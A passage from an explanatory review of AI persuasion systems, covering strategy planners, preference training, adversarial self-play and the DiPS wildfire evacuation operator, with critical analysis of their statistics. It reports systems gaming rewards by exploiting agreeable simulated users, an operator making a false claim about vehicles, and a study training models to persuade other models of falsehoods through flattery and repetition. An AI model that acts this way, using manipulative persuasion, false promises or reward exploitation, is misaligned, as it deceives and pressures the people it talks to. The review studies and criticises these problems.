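Deng and colleagues tested the planner on emotional support, language tutoring and price negotiation. Practice raised the success rate from 73% to 85% in emotional support and from 80% to 84% in tutoring. In negotiation, the planner advised a buyer and learned to bargain harder with practice. The researchers scored each negotiation by how far the agreed price moved from the seller's target (0) to the buyer's (1), counting a failed negotiation as 0. Practice raised the buyer's average score from 0.228 to 0.338, but cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 66.5% to 61.2%.

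A planner like this runs quickly and produces a named strategy on every turn, which helps anyone inspecting the logs. Its weaknesses are the hand-made list of strategies and the simulated practice. He, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove both in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*. Their system, LDPP, finds recurring strategies in recorded conversations and learns which ones lead to good results from those records instead of from a simulated user. On the charity task, it succeeded in 79.5% of conversations, compared with 74.5% for PPDPP. However, its strategies are lists of numbers without names, so an assessor could see that the system used the same strategy on two turns but would have to work out what the strategy was.

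He and colleagues also report a success rate of only 40.0% for the prompting method ProCoT. Nozue and colleagues reached 76.0% using the same method with the ten strategies from the same corpus. Different test conditions presumably explain much of that gap, so a success rate from one paper is a poor guide to how a system would rank in another.

Researchers are still developing trained selectors. In January 2026, Zeng and colleagues trained one that chooses among 27 strategies. Zhang and colleagues trained their wildfire selector with offline Q-learning, which learns from stored dialogues. *PersuaRL* (September 2026) uses reinforcement learning to select and coordinate several expert modules during conversations about motor insurance.

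### Building the choice into the model

Designers can skip the planner and train the language model itself to produce more persuasive replies. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

PersuGPT's second stage of training was an early version of this. At a given point in a conversation, PersuGPT drafted two replies, and another model, trained to play the user, helped simulate the next few turns after each. GPT-4 judged which conversation had gone better, and PersuGPT learned to favour the reply that led to it. Human labellers agreed with GPT-4 on 85 of 100 such comparisons. Human raters gave the full version an average of 4.35, against 4.22 for a similar model without this stage.

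Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, used DPO specifically to teach the choice of strategy. They gave models eleven strategies, including appeals to authority, repetition, flattery, scarcity and fluent wording. For each training example, a model wrote messages using different strategies, and the researchers recorded which ones succeeded. They then paired a success with a failure. In simplified form, the training minimizes

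$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_+}{p_-}\right),$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the successful and the failed strategy, $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.69 when the two are equally likely and 0.29 when the successful one is three times as likely.

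The targets in this study were all language models, and the task was to make them accept a false statement, for example that a writer who had worked in Munich had worked in Paris. For most of the models, the best strategy depended on the topic, which supports the case for adapting. But the same strategies may not work on people. Repetition was the most effective strategy against one of the models, and Moore and colleagues also found that repetition alone could sway a simulated user.

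The paper's results are also weaker than its conclusions. The best test of whether a model has learned to choose a strategy is its success rate when the prompt doesn't name one. In that condition, training raised two models' success rates slightly, from 28.97% to 30.22% and from 68.06% to 69.62%, and lowered a third model's from 44.35% to 40.75%. The gains were often larger when the prompt named a strategy. For example, one model's success rate with flattery rose from 20.84% to 33.51%. Training seems to have made the models better at carrying out some strategies, with little effect on how well they choose between them.

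A system built with preference training runs no slower than an ordinary language model. But unless it also writes out its reasoning, as PersuGPT does, it chooses its strategy internally and leaves no log of the choice for an assessor to inspect.

### The next reaction and the final outcome

Whichever method a designer uses, the system will choose appeals to increase whatever the reward measures. Rewarding the user's next reaction and rewarding the final outcome can lead to opposite choices.

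Reinforcement learning usually handles later rewards through the discounted return, which adds up the rewards from the whole conversation and counts later ones for slightly less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward on turn $t$, $T$ is the number of turns, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reaction counts. Liu and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.97$, so a reward four turns away keeps about 89% of its value.

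Suppose the doubtful donor has just asked another sceptical question, and the chatbot could make a friendly joke or ask what is still bothering the donor. A donation is worth 1. The joke gets a pleasant reply, worth 0.2, and leaves a 20% chance of a donation four turns later. Asking about the doubts gets a cool reply, worth nothing, but leaves a 50% chance.

| | Joke | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Next reaction only ($\gamma = 0$) | 0.20 | 0 |
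| Whole conversation ($\gamma = 0.97$) | $0.20 + 0.89 \times 0.2 \approx 0.38$ | $0.89 \times 0.5 \approx 0.44$ |

A selector picks the joke if it counts only the next reaction, and the question if it counts the whole conversation. But if the chatbot could earn 0.2 for a pleasant reply on each of five turns, small talk alone would be worth about 0.94, more than twice as much as the question. A designer who adds a reward for friendly reactions, perhaps to give the system something to learn from on every turn, may end up with a chatbot that makes small talk instead of persuading.

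The walking study has the same problem. Its bandit learned from ratings of each message, but the study's purpose was to get people moving. Only 28 people completed the motivation questionnaire both before and after the 30 days, and their answers showed no clear change, so higher ratings can't be treated as evidence of success.

Rewarding only the final outcome, however, gives the system little to learn from. Zeng and colleagues therefore reward both an agreement to donate and the final donation, with a penalty if the user has a change of mind. This gives the system earlier feedback and reduces the value of a quick promise that doesn't last, a sensible precaution given how many people in PersuasionForGood broke theirs. But a donation that the user later regrets still receives the full reward unless the designer finds a way to measure the regret.

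### Simulated users who give in too easily

Most selectors that plan for the whole conversation learn from simulated users. Because language models are trained to be helpful, they are poor at playing someone who isn't. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which models playing users were more predictable, cooperative and orderly than people are.

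*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured the effect in customer service. AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at once, put up with the agent's mistakes and never became truly frustrated. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 15.3% of people's.

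A simulated user who agrees too easily inflates the system's score in a test and, in training, also changes what the system learns. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a system can learn to exploit the simulated user's habit of agreeing and win approval without succeeding at the task. For example, if the simulated donor says yes to any polite request, the quickest way to a reward is to ask immediately, so the selector never learns how to respond to doubts.

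The results of Nozue and colleagues may contain an example. Some of their simulated donors started out firmly unwilling to give, and the agent with 31 strategies won over half of them within ten turns. It seems more likely that GPT-4o tends to give in after repeated requests than that the strategies are so powerful. The researchers first tried telling the simulated donors to resist, but dropped the instruction because it made the replies biased and repetitive.

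In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed training the simulated user along with the persuader, in a method called mentalized adversarial self-play (MASP). "Mentalized" means that the system keeps an explicit estimate of the user's state of mind. This estimate consists of short descriptions of what the user believes, wants and intends, plus three numbers for receptivity, commitment and mood. The simulated user replies according to a hidden state $z$. The persuader has only an estimate $\hat z$ based on the conversation, as it would with a real person.

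Progress is the distance the user has moved from their own starting state $z_0$ towards a target state $z^\star$, such as being receptive and intending to donate. Leaving out the weights, it is

$$s_t = \frac{(z_t - z_0)\cdot(z^\star - z_0)}{\lVert z^\star - z_0\rVert^2}.$$

If the state were a single number for willingness to give, starting at 0.2 with a target of 0.8, a rise to 0.5 would count as progress of 0.5. A fall back to 0.4 would reduce it to 0.33. The persuader and the simulated user then get these rewards on each turn:

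$$r^{\text{persuader}} = w_1\,\Delta s - w_2\lVert \hat z - z\rVert^2, \qquad r^{\text{user}} = -w_1\,\Delta s + w_3\,q$$

The $w$ terms are weights, and $\Delta s$ is the change in progress. The persuader earns reward for moving the user towards the target and loses reward for misjudging the user's state of mind. The user earns reward for resisting, but their reward also depends on $q$, which is 1 if a judge model rates the reply as rational for someone in that state and −1 if it doesn't. A user who refuses everything or gives in without a reason therefore loses reward. Training alternates between the persuader and the user, so each has to adapt to the other's changes.

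Liu and colleagues ran 99 test conversations on the charity task, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and a limit of eight exchanges. In the table, the "hard" user was trained by MASP to resist, and the "soft" user is a conventional one that imitates recorded donors. Rational success counts only conversations in which the user agreed and the judge found their behaviour consistently rational up to that point.

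| Persuader | Success, soft user | Success, hard user | Rational success, hard user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASP | 85.9% | 78.8% | 56.6% |
| Planner without adversarial training | 67.7% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Supervised training only | 61.6% | 57.6% | 45.5% |

MASP came first on every measure, and its lead over the planner is statistically clear. On rational success, its lead over supervised training could be due to chance (95% interval: −2 to +24 percentage points). More than a quarter of MASP's successes with the hard user didn't pass the rationality test (last column), which a plain success rate would hide.

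Self-play accounts for only part of the improvement. During the tests, MASP also used two hand-built aids, a warm-up phase before the request and a prompt that helps it close the conversation. Without both aids, its success rate fell to 60.6% with the soft user and 62.6% with the hard user, close to the rates for supervised training alone. When only the warm-up was removed, it still succeeded 72.7% of the time with the hard user, but rational success halved to 28.3%, apparently because the model had learned to ask for a commitment too early.

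Of the 21 conversations that MASP lost with the hard user, 20 contained at least three refusals, and repeated pressure was one of the most common patterns. A real donor who has refused three times should not be asked again, but the persuader's reward gives it no incentive to stop.

All the donors in these tests were simulated, so it is still unknown whether MASP would do better with people. People took part only as annotators, and they agreed with the rationality judge on 91.8% of the 425 turns they checked. Liu and colleagues also tried three different simulated users, and MASP's lowest success rate was 73.7%, so it hadn't just learned the habits of one simulated user.

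## Turning the choice into instructions for the model

A selector's choice is usually a label, such as "credibility appeal", or a number representing one. The system has to turn it into instructions that the language model can follow. For the doubtful donor, the instructions might be to answer from the charity's published accounts, in two sentences, and to leave the request for money until later. Small differences in wording can have large effects. For example, when Nozue and colleagues added descriptions to their agent's list of strategies, it began asking different questions.

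### Filling a gap in a template

The simplest method is to write a fixed prompt with a gap and fill the gap on each turn. Namikoshi, Shamma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms to Drive Adoption of Battery-Electric Vehicles*, did this to make simulated Americans keener on battery-electric vehicles (BEVs). They listed eight things that buyers might care about, such as battery life, charging stations, government incentives and status. A bandit algorithm picked two of these based on the person's age group and gender. The system inserted them after the words "The conversational partner's values for BEV are inferred as follows", and the rest of the prompt told GPT-4 to write one sentence to raise the person's preference for BEVs. GPT-4 also played the buyers, who rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after the attempt to persuade them.

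A template is easy to check because an assessor can read the fixed text once and then read everything that could fill the gap. But the model may repeat the inserted words instead of using them as guidance. GPT-4, given "economic benefits" and "status symbol", told one simulated buyer that an electric car "elevates your status symbol", and the buyer's preference fell from 75 to 35.

Learning which values to insert made no visible difference. The average preference rose by 3.39 points with the bandit, 3.62 with values picked at random and 3.04 with no values in the prompt. Each figure comes from a single run of 1,000 steps, and individual shifts varied so much that gaps of half a point could easily be due to chance. The bandit also had little data to learn from. Eight values make 28 pairs, which gives 112 combinations with four kinds of person, or about nine tries per combination.

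The simulated buyers didn't predict real buyers' responses well either. Namikoshi and colleagues showed them messages from an earlier survey of real people, and each message's average effect on the simulated buyers correlated only weakly (0.22) with its average effect on the people surveyed.

### Rebuilding the outline on every turn

A template changes only a few words. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Salesman*, describe a telephone sales system that rebuilds much more of the prompt on every turn:

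1. A classifier labels what the customer currently wants, such as help with finding an offer in the app.
2. The system uses that label to look up a recommended response in a library, which the researchers compiled beforehand from successful sales calls.
3. It adds the response to a fixed base prompt, along with the customer's profile, details of the promotion and the conversation so far.
4. The language model writes the reply.

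GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The changing outline raised scores by 11.9% for handling objections and 14.8% for guiding customers through the app, compared with a static prompt. The static prompt did slightly better at staying in role and at steering customers away from idle chat. The researchers think this is because inserted templates can sound formulaic and simple tasks don't need them.

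Another comparison in the paper suggests that the outline doesn't always help this much. A model trained only to imitate recorded sales calls averaged 5.69, and adding both reinforcement learning and the outline raised that only to 5.77. The researchers attribute the small gain to the imitation training, which they think gave the model mediocre habits that were hard to change. The full system, which skipped that training, averaged 6.49. Thirty sales professionals playing customers preferred it to the unmodified model in 88.5% of comparisons, but the researchers didn't measure whether it sold more.

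The main attraction of this design for an assessor is the library. Although nobody can read an adaptive system's replies in advance, an assessor can read every recommended response and remove the misleading ones. The model can still depart from these responses, so someone also has to check samples of its actual replies.

### Retrieving examples and rules

A system can also show the model what other people said in similar situations. It stores past exchanges as embeddings, finds those closest to the current conversation and copies their text into the prompt. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Examples convey tone and length better than a description, but the model may copy details that don't apply, such as an offer to send a van to someone who has a car.

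Written rules carry less of this risk. PRINCIPLES, a 2025 system described in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026), holds practice conversations with itself and then summarises what worked as rules of the form "When ..., you should ..., rather than ..., because ...". A rule for the charity chatbot might be that when a donor asks where the money goes, it should cite the accounts rather than tell a story, because a story doesn't answer the question. In later conversations, the system retrieves the rules that fit. Its designers can read the rules and edit them without retraining the model.

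### Getting advice from a second model

Some systems write new guidance for every reply. In *MA²P*, one agent writes a specific strategy for the turn, and a separate persuader agent uses it to write the reply. A shared memory holds the strategies from earlier turns, along with the conversation and estimates of the user's state of mind.

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, add a critic that comments on a plan before the model acts on it. In one of their examples, a simulated donor says that donations are a waste of money. The system then goes through these steps:

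1. The language model drafts a plan, which is to talk about the charity's achievements.
2. It lists four possible outcomes, two good and two bad.
3. A small neural network, trained on 2,500 stored conversations, estimates how likely each outcome is under that plan. Here it gives 0.11 for the donor becoming curious and 0.58 for the donor remaining unconvinced.
4. The model reads these estimates and revises the plan. It now decides to address the scepticism and share financial reports or endorsements from third parties.

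The researchers told the simulated donors to be sceptical and let them give up to two dollars. Donations averaged 87 cents with the critic and 54 cents when GPT-4 reasoned about its replies without one. When the critic gave only a number for the chance of success, the average was 53 cents, so the critic's advice seems to have helped only when it described what might go wrong.

Because the critic works with written outcomes, a designer could add outcomes the operator wants to avoid, such as a donor who gives but feels pressured. The stored conversations would need to contain examples of them. Hong and colleagues didn't try this, and they acknowledge their method has no mechanism for preventing harmful uses.

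### What models do without being told

Language models use persuasion strategies even when nobody asks them to, so an instruction either reinforces or counteracts what they already do. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each began with a question adapted from a Reddit post about politics, marketing, mental health or general knowledge. A simulated user then responded in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. In half of the conversations, the researchers prompted the model to be persuasive.

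Without that instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The table compares three common techniques. "Framing" means presenting something so that people see it in a particular way, and "reflective thinking" means encouraging users to think a question through for themselves.

| Technique | Not asked to persuade | Told to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% |
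| Framing | 34.3% | about 53% |
| Reflective thinking | about 21% | 3.7% |

When told to persuade, the models relied even more on argument and largely stopped encouraging users to reflect. But the doubtful donor may need to be asked what is bothering them more than they need another fact. A designer who wants the model to ask such questions probably has to say so explicitly, since telling it to "be persuasive" seems to have the opposite effect.

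The audit also suggests that a plain model adapts its strategies less than one might expect from its fluent replies. The topic made a large difference. For example, 53.1% of replies in conversations about mental health contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. The user's response style mattered much less, and logical appeal was the most common technique for all 15 styles. If the same holds for real users, a selector that responds to their reactions would do something the model doesn't do by itself.

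However, some of these results may reflect the audit's setup. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the replies, and in a test only about 58% of the techniques it named matched those marked by human annotators. The claim that virtually every reply is persuasive is therefore probably too strong, especially as ordinary encouragement counts as a technique. The prompt for the persuasive condition also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information, and that description may have led to more explanation and argument. A different instruction to persuade might change the replies in other ways.

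### DiPS: five ways to talk to a resident

DiPS (Dialogue Policy Selection), the wildfire system introduced earlier, combines a learned selector with descriptions and retrieved examples. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Southern California presented it at the SIGDIAL conference in 2026.

They treat each call as a process with a hidden state $s_t$, which includes what the resident believes and feels at turn $t$ and how dangerous they think the fire is. The operator observes only the resident's words. The selector works from an embedding that leaves out the operator's side of the conversation, so it has no direct record of which strategies it has already tried or what the operator has promised.

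The five strategies come from an earlier experiment, analysed in *Common Strategy Patterns of Persuasion* (To, Nasihati Gilani and Traum, 2023). People playing a disaster manager tried to get residents out of a simulated town as a fire spread. Actors had recorded the residents' lines, and an experimenter chose which line to play. The 104 transcribed calls averaged about 35 seconds, and 85% succeeded.

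DiPS has one strategy for each of the five residents or small groups in that town, based on how operators talked to them. Choosing the "Lindsay" strategy means talking to the current resident as operators talked to Lindsay, so the sample exchanges in the prompt come from Lindsay's calls.

### Learning from stored calls

DiPS trains its selector on stored calls, where only the last turn of a successful one receives a reward of 1. To identify which earlier choices made success more likely, the selector learns $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the future reward from using strategy $a$ in state $s$.

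Ordinary Q-learning trains this estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $s'$ is the state on the next turn. The maximum covers every strategy, including ones that nobody used in that state. Suppose a resident refuses to leave without a relative. In the stored calls, reassurance works 60% of the time at this point and firm orders 40%. No operator ever tried a risk comparison here, but the network still produces a number for it, say 0.9. Ordinary Q-learning takes that guess as the value of reaching this point and passes it back to earlier turns. A live system would eventually try the comparison and correct the mistake, but a system that learns only from stored calls can't.

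Implicit Q-Learning, or IQL, avoids this by never using the scores of untried strategies during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a separate estimate, $V(s)$, which they fit only to choices that appear in the data. They do this by minimizing

$$\lvert \tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\rvert\, u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

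The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the formula treats errors in both directions equally, and $V$ is the average. If $\tau$ is 0.9, the formula penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best choice in the data. In the example, with reassurance and orders equally common, the average is 0.50 and $V$ is 0.58, which is close to the 0.6 for reassurance and well below the invented 0.9. The training target for $Q$ then becomes $r + \gamma V(s')$.

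This protection applies only during training. To turn the scores into choices, Kostrikov and colleagues train a policy to imitate the stored choices, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. This keeps the policy close to the data. Zhang and colleagues skip that step. DiPS scores all five strategies and uses the one with the highest score, so it can still choose an untried strategy because its score is inflated.

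### One turn with Mary

In the example from the conference slides by Zhang and colleagues, the operator tells a resident called Mary that there is a mandatory evacuation order. Mary replies that she can't go because her husband isn't back. The operator says that the fire is moving fast, and Mary answers that she won't leave him behind and wants help to reach him. The selector then scores the five strategies:

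| Strategy | The resident it comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | A babysitter who is anxious about taking two children away without their parents' approval | 2.44 |
| Ross | A driver stranded with elderly passengers, who needs a vehicle | 2.20 |
| Niki | A cooperative woman at home with her husband | 1.92 |
| Bob | A man absorbed in his work, who thinks he has time | 1.31 |
| Michelle | A sceptic who trusts her well-prepared house | 1.18 |

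The system chooses the Lindsay strategy and assembles the prompt. Besides the basic instructions for an emergency operator, it contains:

- the recent turns of the conversation
- the strategy description, which is to acknowledge the concern first, then offer a specific coordinated action, and to calm the resident before giving directions
- examples from calls that used this strategy, such as promising to send a unit to find someone whom a resident won't leave without.

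The full prompt template also includes an instruction for the model to skip any part of the strategy that doesn't fit what the resident has said. This is a useful safeguard because the strategy's description comes from conversations with someone else.

The model's reply begins, "Mary, we won't leave him behind." The operator says a unit is on its way to find her husband, promises to stay on the line, and asks her to start moving towards the pickup point. When Mary answers, the selector scores the strategies again.

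The example is probably an illustration rather than a record of a real test, because in the study's own profiles Mary is a 77-year-old who lives alone with her dog. With only one reward of 1 per call, the expected total can't exceed 1, yet all five scores do. Either the researchers rescaled the scores or the network overestimates all five. The choice depends only on their order, but they can't be read as probabilities of success.

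### Results with people

Zhang and colleagues compared DiPS with two simpler operators. The zero-shot operator was the same language model with only basic instructions. The RAG operator also received examples, but they came from one shared pool of successful operators' lines, and it did not choose a strategy. Each volunteer picked a resident to play, talked to all three operators in random order and reported whether each operator had convinced them to leave.

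DiPS came first with 79%, ahead of the zero-shot operator with 74% and RAG with 68%. The researchers emphasise that each of the other two had a weak spot. Zero-shot managed only 55% with residents from the earlier experiment, and RAG only 66% with new ones. But these percentages give every resident equal weight, even though volunteers played Lindsay 15 times per operator and Niki only twice. Counting conversations instead gives a different picture:

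| Residents | Measure | Zero-shot | RAG | DiPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the earlier experiment | Average of residents | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| | Conversations | 18 of 26 (69%) | 18 of 26 (69%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| New | Average of residents | 89% | 66% | 88% |
| | Conversations | 24 of 28 (86%) | 17 of 28 (61%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The zero-shot operator's 55% depends heavily on five conversations with Bob and Niki, so it is little evidence of a weakness. DiPS and zero-shot did equally well on new residents, the best test of whether the selector has learned something general. The evidence that RAG is weak with new residents is more convincing, and it fits the concern that examples from other people's situations can mislead the model.

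Even the small lead over zero-shot may not come from the selector. In this experiment, the DiPS prompt contained the last ten turns of conversation, while the other two prompts contained six. It also included an instruction to adapt the reply to what the resident had said, which the other two lacked. The strategy descriptions weren't in the prompt yet, so these results are for a version that conveyed the selector's choice only through examples.

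The results also include no conversations with Michelle, the sceptic who believes her house is safe. Most of the other residents need transport, reassurance or help for someone else. Michelle has to change her mind about the danger, so she would have been a particularly good test of persuasion.

### Why the first simulation gave the opposite ranking

In the earlier trials with simulated residents, DiPS came last at 63%, behind zero-shot (81%) and RAG (78%). The slides list three possible explanations: the simulated residents didn't behave like people, the prompts gave the model too little information, or changing strategy during a call made the operator incoherent. According to the slides, the human study showed that the first explanation was the right one.

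The human study makes unrealistic residents a likely cause, but it doesn't rule out thin prompts. The researchers then changed several things at once. They gave the simulated residents explicit barriers, so that Ross, for example, wouldn't agree without a transport plan. They simplified the instructions for the language model that judged whether calls had succeeded. They also added the strategy descriptions to the DiPS prompt, including information about residents' concerns. DiPS rose to 92% after these changes, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

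The judge adds further uncertainty. In the first simulation, it agreed with human annotators on 72% of calls. It was usually stricter than they were, and often marked a conditional agreement as "maybe" where they counted a success. These disagreements don't explain the reversal, because DiPS also came last in the human annotators' ratings. The improved judge agreed with a person about 90% of the time, which leaves about five doubtful results in every 50 calls. In the improved simulation, DiPS beat zero-shot by only two calls in 50 (92% against 88%), and on new residents both scored 96%.

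The improved simulation is more informative about the parts of the system. The next table compares the learned selector with a random one, with the same kinds of material in the prompt for both. It uses the definitions in the paper's appendix because the main text labels some of the random conditions differently.

| What the chosen strategy adds to the prompt | Learned choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
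| Description and its own examples | 92% | 71% |
| Description, with examples from a shared pool | 86% | 78% |
| Description only | 80% | 72% |
| Its own examples only | 80% (84% in the appendix) | 69% |

The learned choice did better than random choice in every row, which is the best evidence that the selector had learned something useful. In the electric-car study, by contrast, random choice did just as well. The plain zero-shot operator, which used no strategy, still scored 88%, more than any version in the table except the complete one. Giving the model a strategy therefore makes it perform worse if the strategy is wrong or poorly explained, so a designer who builds only half of such a system may be better off without it.

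Zhang and colleagues also report a 51% success rate for using a mismatched strategy throughout the call, but this figure is an average over every pairing of resident and strategy, including the matched ones. In the full results, calls to the five residents from the earlier experiment succeeded 20 times out of 25 (80%) with their own strategy and 37 times out of 100 with someone else's. So a wrong strategy lowered the success rate more than the 51% figure suggests. The details need checking, though, because the appendix lists this condition as having neither a description nor examples in the prompt. If that were true, the strategies couldn't have made any difference.

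### Where human operators did better

Human operators still did better than the language models. With the four residents that both groups dealt with, they succeeded in 89% of calls, compared with 72% for the three language-model operators combined. Most of the gap came from Ross (93% against 50%) and Niki (100% against 50%, though volunteers played Niki only six times).

Ross already accepts that the fire is dangerous, but he needs a vehicle for passengers who can't walk. In one call, a human operator immediately says that a van is coming, and Ross agrees. In another, the zero-shot operator keeps ordering him to evacuate, then claims that rescue units are overwhelmed and can't send a vehicle. Ross gives up on the call. The human operators often offered help early. To and colleagues found that the first proposal was a commitment or an offer in 41 of the 98 calls that contained one.

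The comparison is not quite fair to the language models. The human operators could send a vehicle within the simulation, but the language models had none, and their prompts didn't mention any. The human operators also talked to recorded residents, who couldn't raise anything unexpected, while the language models talked to volunteers, who could type whatever they liked. The language models succeeded in 77–84% of calls when volunteers kept to the expected script, but in only 47–60% when volunteers made new demands. Part of the human operators' lead may therefore come from having easier residents to persuade.

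Even so, better wording can't make up for the lack of a van. A system like this should have access to the dispatch records, and its instructions should state what help is available and forbid it from promising anything else. Otherwise, training and retrieved examples will make it more likely to make promises, because promises get people to agree. If no unit is looking for Mary's husband, the reply that persuaded her is false, and she may leave without him because of it.

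### Whether changing strategy during a call helps

DiPS chooses a strategy again on every turn, so its designers assume that changing strategy partway through a call can help. The training data can't show whether it does, because each stored call has the same strategy label on every turn, based on which resident the operator was talking to. Human operators may well have changed their approach during a call. They made more than one proposal in 65 of the 98 calls that had any. But the labels don't record changes within a call, so the selector had no labelled examples of a change and its result.

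This also limits Implicit Q-Learning, which looks for the best of several choices made in similar situations. In these data, Ross's words always come with the Ross strategy and Bob's with the Bob strategy. The selector can compare strategies only where two residents said similar things, and most of its other scores are guesses about combinations that never occurred. It may have learned mainly to recognise which of the five original residents the current one sounds like. That could still be useful and would explain why the selector beats random choice, but it is different from learning what to try after an appeal fails.

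A direct test of choosing a strategy again on every turn would compare it with choosing once, after the resident's first few replies, and keeping that strategy for the rest of the call. Zhang and colleagues didn't include this comparison. The closest available figures are for the residents from the earlier experiment in the improved simulation. DiPS succeeded in 22 of 25 of those calls, and using each resident's own strategy throughout succeeded in 20 of 25. A gap of two calls is too small to show that choosing again on every turn made any difference.

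## Testing whether the choice of appeal changes minds

The trials of DiPS left open whether changing strategy partway through a conversation helps. A more basic question is whether the choice of appeal affects people much at all. Some researchers have studied this in recorded conversations, where persuaders chose their own appeals, while others have run experiments that assign strategies at random. Recordings take fewer resources to study, but they can make an appeal that has no effect look harmful.

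### Strategies and donations in recorded conversations

PersuasionForGood records both what the persuaders said and who donated. After three language models had labelled the persuaders' turns, Petrova and colleagues tested whether the labels predicted donations. They grouped the 41 strategies into 11 categories and fitted a statistical model that estimates a persuadee's chance of donating from the categories the persuader used. They measured its fit with a pseudo $R^2$:

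$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{model}}}{\ln L_{\text{null}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the actual donations, and $L_{\text{null}}$ is the probability if everyone has the same 54% chance of donating. A pseudo $R^2$ of 0 means that the labels don't improve the prediction, and 1 means perfect prediction. The result was between 0.011 and 0.016, depending on which language model had supplied the labels. Given a random donor and a random non-donor, the fitted model would correctly pick out the donor 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the persuadee's average sentiment and interest raised the pseudo $R^2$ to about 0.08.

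Logical appeals, meaning rational arguments or arguments about a donation's impact, did slightly better than other appeals. They multiplied the odds of a donation by 1.36, which would raise a 50% chance to about 58%. This result is fragile, because neither this category nor any other was statistically significant when Petrova and colleagues tested each one separately and corrected for running eleven tests.

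Emotional appeals had no clear association with donations in either direction. The language model that supplied the main set of labels put only 6% of persuader turns in the category that covers empathy, stories, sympathy and fear, and it applied the specific label "emotional appeal" to just 76 turns out of 10,600. That is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The category also leaves out guilt, which Petrova and colleagues put under norms and morality. Wang and colleagues count guilt as an emotional appeal, and anyone using their definition would get a worse impression of emotional appeals from the same conversations, because guilt was the one strategy that went with significantly fewer donations:

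| When guilt first appeared | Dialogues | Persuadees who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 913 | 56.0% |
| Early | 37 | 45.9% |
| Midway | 35 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 15.6% |

Only the figure for late guilt differs significantly from the 56.0%. Overall, dialogues with guilt had a donation rate about 23 percentage points lower. This held for the labels from each of the three language models, even though only 16 dialogues received the guilt label from all three.

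Petrova and colleagues suggest that guilt provokes resistance by making people feel their freedom of choice is under threat. They also acknowledge that persuaders may turn to guilt after sensing resistance. The timing fits this second explanation well, since a persuader who first tries guilt near the end of a conversation has probably already heard at least one refusal.

The same doubt applies to the most promising strategy, reciprocity, which includes offering to match a donation. Persuadees donated in 72.2% of the dialogues that contained it and 52.2% of those without it. But the researchers' example begins "That's great! Every bit helps", which sounds like a reply to someone who has already agreed to donate.

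The low pseudo $R^2$ could also be due to the statistical model's coarse inputs, which record only whether a category appeared somewhere in the dialogue. Rational arguments appeared in 56% of dialogues, but the inputs don't show whether they came in answer to a doubt or in the middle of a story about someone's lost job. An adaptive selector depends on timing, which this analysis mostly leaves out.

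### How resistance distorts the comparison

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a charity chatbot talks to 100 receptive users and 100 resistant ones. 70% of the receptive users and 20% of the resistant ones donate, whatever the chatbot says. It tries guilt on 50% of the resistant users and on 10% of the receptive ones, who rarely seem to need it.

| | Guilt used | Guilt not used |
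|---|---|---|
| Receptive users | 7 of 10 (70%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Resistant users | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Everyone | 17 of 60 (28%) | 73 of 140 (52%) |

In the invented data, guilt has no effect on anyone, yet the bottom row suggests that it cuts donations from 52% to 28%. This is confounding, because resistance affects both the choice of strategy and the outcome, which makes the effect of resistance look like an effect of the strategy. The 24-point gap is about the size of the real one. The recorded conversations would therefore look much the same if guilt were harmless, though this doesn't prove that it is.

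Comparing users who were equally resistant can correct for this, but only to the extent that resistance is measured accurately. Petrova and colleagues tried something similar by adjusting for the persuadee's sentiment and interest, and guilt still appeared to lower the odds of a donation by 40%. Suppose that a classifier in the invented example sorts users into receptive and resistant with 80% accuracy. Among the users it labels resistant, 22% donate after a guilt appeal and 36% without one. Among those it labels receptive, the figures are 42% and 64%. About three quarters of the false effect remains after the adjustment.

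Adjusting for sentiment has a second problem. Petrova and colleagues averaged sentiment over the whole conversation, including the turns after the guilt appeal. If guilt upsets people, part of the appeal's effect shows up as lower sentiment, and the adjustment removes that part. So the adjusted figure could be too high or too low.

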